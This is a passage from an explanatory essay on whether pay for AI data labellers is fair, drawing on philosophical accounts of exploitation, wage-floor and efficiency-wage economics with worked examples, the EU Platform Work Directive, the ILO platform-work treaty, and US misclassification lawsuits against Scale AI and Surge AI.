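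Others say that a fair deal must leave people able to meet their basic needs. This view fits the unease many people feel about American labellers who still need food aid. It works less well for someone who labels for two hours a week, since no one expects two hours' pay to cover the rent. It would also make a trade between two very poor people unfair, because neither can meet the other's needs.

Wertheimer's own standard is the price that a competitive market would produce if neither side took special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. This seems the most useful test for labelling, because the problems with the best evidence are ignorance of the terms and weak competition between buyers. Under this standard, pay for the batch will rise towards $20 if buyers compete for scarce labellers, whatever the labellers' outside options are, but competition among labellers will keep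 it low if there are more of them than there is work. Wertheimer accepts that a price can be unjust without being exploitative.

Some philosophers think it matters why the worker's alternatives are poor. Hillel Steiner argues that a $2 wage is exploitative only if the worker would have earned more without some earlier injustice, though the employer need not have committed it. On this view, whether platforms exploited Venezuelans depends on what caused their country's collapse. A speaker at a Data Labelers Association event that Koebler describes similarly compared today's technology companies with the British company that once ruled Kenya.

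Robert Goodin replies that taking advantage of vulnerable people is wrong whatever made them vulnerable. Zwolinski objects that profiting from an injustice isn't always exploitation, since a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack exploits nobody. Both objections seem strong. A history of injustice may well explain why a labeller's alternatives are poor, and may give someone a duty to improve them, but the fairness of a particular wage seems to depend more on its terms than on that history.

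It can also be hard to say who the exploiter is. A vendor may pay labellers badly because the AI company pays the vendor so little per task, and the AI company may never learn what the labellers earn. Some philosophers therefore attribute exploitation partly to the structure of a market, which can make treating people unfairly the most profitable choice for firms.

None of these accounts produces an agreed fair wage for a batch of labels, but the objection doesn't depend on one. If the water seller wrongs the hiker, then a voluntary deal that benefits both sides can wrong one of them. A defender of the argument has to deny that the seller does anything wrong, and some philosophers come close to this. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that the weaker party's consent is morally valid in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, these cases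 aren't wrong.

### Whether an unfair deal can be worse than none

The nonworseness claim is that even an unfair deal cannot be worse than leaving the labeller with nothing. It is harder to answer because showing that the deal is unfair does not refute it.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that the nonworseness claim doesn't address the complaint, because showing that a worker benefits doesn't show that the pay is fair. If the claim didn't require consent, it would imply that forcing people to work can't be wrong as long as they end up better off, and that wouldn't answer someone who objected to the force.

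Faraci also distinguishes whether the employer acts wrongly from whether anyone else should stop it, two questions that are often confused in the debate. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others, so an act can be wrong even if its result is better than the alternative. Similarly, a buyer might wrong its labellers by paying them unfairly, even though a boycott that cost them their jobs would be a mistake. Zwolinski's 2007 paper was mainly about outside interference, and its case there is considerably stronger than the case that low-paying employers do nothing wrong.

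Kates tries to show where the duty to pay more comes from. If A bakes a cake alone and offers B a slice, B can't complain that the slice is small, because the cake is A's. Now suppose A supplies the oven and ingredients and B does the baking. A was free to choose another baker, but once they have made the cake together, it belongs to both, and A can't decide alone how much B gets. Kates argues that defenders of sweatshops describe wages as help, as if employers were giving away slices of their own cake, when workers helped to bake it.

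This answers the puzzle about Apple and Mapple. Mapple owes Chinese workers nothing because they made nothing for it, while Apple owes its workers a share of what they made together. Labellers are in the same position as Apple's workers. Powell and Zwolinski could still say that workers give up their claim to a larger share when they accept the wage. But if a worker has to waive that claim to get a job at all, the waiver may just be another result of the worker's weak position.

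Kates's argument is less helpful for deciding how big the share should be. Two people can reasonably split a cake in half, but a chatbot is the product of thousands of labellers, as well as engineers, computers and a large part of the internet.

One can also accept the nonworseness claim and draw the opposite conclusion. If underpaying poor people is no worse than ignoring them, perhaps ignoring them is worse than most people think, in which case Mapple would deserve some of the criticism that Apple gets. This position is consistent, but it does not defend Apple's wages.

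### What individual rationality does establish

If labellers understand the terms, their acceptance is good evidence that they have no better option. A ban or boycott of badly paid labelling will therefore usually leave people worse off if they lose the job and get nothing in its place.

Accepting the pay doesn't show that a labeller gains much from it. If a labeller has a $10 outside option and $14 is just enough to make up for the extra effort of careful work, then at exactly $14 they earn no rent and would do just as well elsewhere. Only the buyer benefits. Acceptance shows that the labeller is no worse off, which isn't enough to conclude that the deal benefits both sides. A buyer therefore has less basis for claiming to help its labellers the closer it cuts their pay to the minimum they will accept.

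Economists use the individual rationality constraint to predict whether someone will take a job and to find the cheapest contract a buyer can offer, not to judge whether the pay is fair. The constraint takes the worker's outside option as given, whether that is a well-paid profession or hunger. The theory does not imply that workers deserve only the least they would accept.

In the first half of the twentieth century, the economists Arthur Pigou and Joan Robinson defined exploitation as paying workers less than their marginal product, which is the value that employing one more of them adds. By this definition, a labeller can willingly accept a job and still be exploited, as in the 55-cent example if each additional task is worth 55 cents to the buyer. But this technical definition doesn't settle what is fair either. The first labeller who speaks a rare language may add far more to a model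 than the two-hundredth, though both do the same work and most people would want them to get the same pay.

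## Wage floors as a third constraint

A labeller with poor alternatives will accept very low pay, and neither individual rationality nor incentive compatibility stops a buyer from offering it. A wage floor does. It is a minimum, set by law or by the buyer's own policy, below which pay may not fall, and it adds a third constraint to the buyer's problem:

pay ≥ hourly floor × hours worked.

The wage floor doesn't depend on a labeller's outside option, so it protects labellers however bad their alternatives are. But people disagree about how high the floor should be, which payments count as pay and which hours count as work.

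### Four standards for pay

The legal minimum wage is the least an employer may pay an employee in a given place. In data labelling, the most active defenders of this minimum are lawyers who sue on workers' behalf. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* argues that companies classify labellers as independent contractors to avoid paying lawful wages. Contractors have no right to a minimum wage under California law, so a labeller's classification can matter more than the level of the minimum.

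A living wage is enough to meet basic needs where the worker lives, and is usually higher than the legal minimum. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, recommends that buyers of labelling pay it. The hourly figure normally assumes full-time work. A worker paid for 29 hours a week, the median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, would earn less than three-quarters of a 40-hour week's pay at the same rate.

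Equal pay for the same task means that a labeller in Nairobi is paid as much as one in Pittsburgh. Kates doesn't propose this, but Kates's argument that workers own a share of what they help to make gives it some support, because the two labellers have made the same thing. The main objection is that buyers hire in poorer countries partly because labour there is cheap. If they had to pay everyone the American rate, some would hire only Americans.

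Paying labellers in proportion to their contribution gives them a share of the value their labels add. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl have argued for a similar scheme for everyone whose data trains AI, and Wang and Ipeirotis designed a version for labelling. It appeals to people who think AI companies keep too much of what labellers create. But it doesn't set a wage floor, because a careful labeller whose answers only duplicate what the buyer already has adds almost no value and would earn almost nothing for an hour's work.

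### A $7 floor in the running example

With no wage floor and one checked answer, the buyer pays the labeller with a $2 outside option an average of $6.75 for careful work, all of it through the $7.50 bonus.

Now suppose the buyer must pay at least $7 for the hour. If it pays a flat $7, the labeller has $3 left after the effort of careful work and $6 after guessing, and so guesses. The floor raises the labeller's income without improving the labels, as any other increase in flat pay would.

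To get careful work, the buyer still has to offer a bonus, and the cost depends on whether that bonus counts towards the floor:

| Rule | Answers checked | Base | Bonus | Expected pay for careful work | Extra pay compared with the cheapest careless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1 | $0 | $7.50 | $6.75 | $3.75 |
| $7 guaranteed, bonus on top | 1 | $7.00 | $7.50 | $13.75 | $6.75 |
| $7 guaranteed, bonus on top | 10 | $7.00 | $3.43 | $10.19 | $3.19 |
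| Bonus counts towards an average of $7 | 1 | $0.25 | $7.50 | $7.00 | $0 |

A guaranteed base of $7 roughly doubles the expected pay of the labeller with poor alternatives, bringing it within 25 cents of the $14 that the labeller with a $10 outside option gets. The second labeller gains nothing from the floor because their base pay is already $7.25. If the bonus counts towards the floor, the first labeller gains only 25 cents.

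The last column shows what care costs the buyer. Careless work costs $3 without a floor and $7 with either kind of floor. If the bonus counts toward the floor, careful work also costs $7, so the buyer may as well ask for it. If the bonus is paid on top of the floor, care is more expensive than it was without the floor.

Fahn and colleagues' model of good and bad jobs has no wage floor, but adding one to the running example can change which job the buyer offers, depending on whether bonuses count towards the floor. Suppose, as before, that careful work is worth $3.50 more to the buyer than guesses. Without a floor, the buyer pays the labeller $3 to guess. If the buyer must guarantee $7 before any bonus and makes one check, it still prefers guesses and pays $7 for them. If the bonus counts towards a floor at the same hourly rate, the buyer switches to careful work.

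A guaranteed floor also gives the buyer a stronger reason to improve its checks. Moving from one check to ten saves the buyer $3.56 a batch with the floor and 75 cents without it. Even perfect checks wouldn't bring expected pay below $10, which is the $7 guarantee plus the $3 that care costs the labeller.

Under the cheap version in the last row, careful labellers average $7 a batch and guessers average $4, but a batch pays only 25 cents when the checked answer is wrong. If the law requires the buyer to top up every batch to $7, a wrong answer pays $7 and a right one $7.75, and the 75-cent difference is far too small to make care worthwhile. Applying the wage floor to a week's average pay doesn't help, because a guesser who completes 40 batches earns about $160 and is topped up to $280, which is about what a careful labeller earns for much more effort. The cheap version therefore works only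 if the buyer sets its rates so that careful labellers average $7 and is allowed to pay guessers less. A company can adopt this as its own policy, but a minimum wage that protects every worker wouldn't allow it.

The buyer can also weaken a floor by not counting some of the labeller's hours. If each one-hour batch comes with 20 minutes of unpaid waiting, $7 a batch is $5.25 an hour. A floor of $7 an hour that counted waiting and training would require $9.33 a batch, and would give the buyer a reason to reduce waiting.

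### When better pay makes labellers careful

A buyer that has to pay guessers $7 can still stop giving them work. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz built a theory on this threat in 1984, in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. Dismissal deters only people who would be worse off without the job, so an employer may choose to pay more than it needs to fill the position. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage.

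Suppose the buyer pays $7 flat, checks one answer in each batch and gives no more work to anyone who gets it wrong. Keeping the job can replace the $7.50 bonus only if it is worth at least that much. After subtracting effort, careful work is worth $1 a batch more than the $2 outside option. If the work never runs out, a careful labeller who keeps the job can expect ten more batches before an unlucky mistake ends it. Keeping the job is therefore worth $10, so a flat $7 produces careful work without a bonus.

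The calculation changes if the job may end anyway, perhaps because the AI company cancels the project. The table gives the flat pay that makes careful work worthwhile under two kinds of check. With ten checks, the buyer drops anyone who gets fewer than eight right.

| Chance after each batch that the job ends for other reasons | Flat pay needed, one check | Flat pay needed, ten checks |
|---|---|---|
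| 0% | $6.75 | $6.24 |
| 5% | $7.14 | $6.42 |
| 20% | $8.63 | $7.10 |
| 50% | $14.25 | $9.67 |

At $7 with one check, the threat works only if the project lasts about 31 batches on average. With ten checks, five or six batches are enough. Better pay is therefore most likely to improve quality when the work is regular and the checks are reliable, and it does little to improve the work of a labeller who expects the project to close next week.

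Unfair suspensions have the same effect as cancelled projects. If a platform removes 5% of labellers after each batch for no good reason, a flat $7 with one check no longer makes care worthwhile, because careful labellers are too likely to lose the job anyway. A buyer that relies on the threat of removal therefore has a financial reason to explain its decisions, hear appeals and correct mistakes.

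The threat of dismissal also depends on what happens to labellers after they lose the job. A labeller whose buyer pays $7 loses by being dismissed if the alternatives are worth $2. But if the law makes every buyer pay $7 and the labeller can find another batch at once, they lose nothing. Shapiro and Stiglitz argue that high wages at every firm reduce the number of jobs, and the resulting unemployment makes people afraid of dismissal. A long unpaid wait for the next project could have the same effect on labellers. The efficiency-wage argument is thus a better reason for a single buyer to pay more than its competitors than for a law that covers all of them, which needs a different justification, such as fairness.

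Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment provides some support for the theory, since higher pay seemed to improve people's work when they could lose the pay. But each person did only one short job, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether higher wages keep labellers careful for months.

### Fewer jobs, or jobs for AI

Critics usually object that wage floors price people out of work. Labelling jobs seem especially at risk, because a buyer can move the work to another country within days or give it to an AI.

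Suppose an AI could label the batch as accurately as a careful person for $8. Without a floor, the labeller with the $2 outside option costs $6.75 and keeps the job. With a guaranteed $7 and a bonus on top, the labeller costs $13.75, or $10.19 with ten checks, both more than the AI. If the bonus counts towards the floor, the labeller costs $7 and keeps the job. A floor that gives more to labellers who stay employed therefore puts more jobs at risk. The risk is smaller for preference labels, since a buyer who wants to know what people think can't get that from an AI.

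Research on minimum wages is more reassuring than this example. In a 2019 paper, Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues studied 138 increases in American state minimum wages and found that additional jobs at or just above each new minimum roughly made up for the jobs lost below it. But they found some evidence of job losses in industries whose products can easily come from elsewhere, and labelling is an extreme case.

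The economist John Horton ran an experiment closer to labelling, on a website where companies hire freelancers. Some employers, chosen at random, had to pay a minimum hourly wage. Slightly fewer of them hired anyone, but the hours they bought fell substantially. They also hired more productive people, who finished sooner. This suggests that a wage floor for labellers would benefit the most skilled and push out some of the least skilled, including people who label because they have few other options.

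Buyers with a lot of power over pay can often afford to raise it. A buyer that pays 5 cents for a task worth 55 cents would still make a good profit if it paid 10, and would attract more workers.

AI may reduce the number of jobs even without a wage floor. In Fahn and colleagues' model, AI makes good jobs less profitable, so firms advertise fewer vacancies and workers take longer to find a job, which worsens their alternatives. They think stronger bargaining power for workers, for instance through unions, would help, because a firm that has to share its gains with workers profits less from replacing a good job with a bad one.

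These arguments count more against a high wage floor in one country than against a moderate one that applies wherever the buyer hires. An AI company that promises its labellers a living wage in every country is still bound by that promise if it moves the work, though it can still replace the labellers with AI.

### European and international law

The European Union's Platform Work Directive is the most important new law for labellers in Europe. It sets out what member states' own laws must achieve. Its main provision is a presumption of employment, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a post on a personal blog. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Directive sets no wage, but it affects pay by bringing more people under the minimum-wage laws and collective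 agreements that protect employees.

The Directive also gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). For a labeller whom an automated system has locked out, these rights could matter as much as a higher wage. They would also help make removal procedures fair, which the efficiency-wage argument depends on. The Directive applies to online work too, although public debate has mostly concerned couriers and drivers.

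EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws. About half of the other 24 countries were debating bills. Two days later, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that four had met the deadline. The fourth seems to be Lithuania, because Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists it as a subject alongside the other three.

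Countries that missed the deadline risk fines, but a directive generally creates no obligations for private companies until a country has put it into national law. A labeller in Germany therefore can't yet use the presumption against a platform. Stawiska adds that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing worker protections.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. ITF's *Historic victory for platform workers*, a statement by an international federation of transport unions, describes it as the first binding international labour standard for such work. An ILO treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, however, and B.T.'s *Global aftale skal sikre millioner i digitale job* (2026) points out that governments must still turn it into national law. In the long run, the treaty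 could matter more than the Directive for labellers in Kenya or Venezuela, whom European law doesn't protect.

### American lawsuits

In the United States, the main dispute is whether labellers are employees. California presumes that they are unless the company passes the ABC test. The company must prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. The second condition will be especially hard for a labelling vendor to prove, because labelling is its usual business.

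Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Scale AI recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused pay when tasks ran over the time limit. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by a law firm that represents workers, adds allegations that the company took screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

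The two sides settled for $12.5 million, and the court has given preliminary approval. Scale AI denies liability, so the settlement doesn't establish that the allegations are true or that labellers are employees. King & Siegel, a law firm looking for clients with similar claims, takes the settlement as a sign that Scale AI would have struggled to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the expense of a trial.

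Clarkson filed a similar lawsuit against Surge AI in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports the claim that the company deliberately misclassified its labellers and gained a "major windfall in labor costs". Clarkson says the suits against both companies allege unpaid training and violations of minimum-wage and overtime law. No court appears to have ruled on the claims against Surge AI.

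| Case | Main claims | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McKinney v. Scale AI | Misclassification, reduced or refused pay | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary approval, liability denied |
| Class action against Surge AI | Misclassification, unpaid training, pay below the minimum wage | Allegations, with no known ruling or settlement |
| US Labor Department investigation of Scale AI | Possible breaches of labour law | Dropped in May 2025 |

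The federal investigation also covered the staffing firm HireArt and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Gazetteer SF reports that the department dropped the investigation on the day another worker sued Scale AI. She alleged that she had been a full-time employee, that she got no meal or rest breaks, and that the company discouraged her from recording overtime. If she is right, employee status alone doesn't guarantee that a company will count all of a worker's hours.

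The McKinney settlement covers people who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, so labellers who did the same tasks in Pennsylvania or Nairobi get nothing from it.
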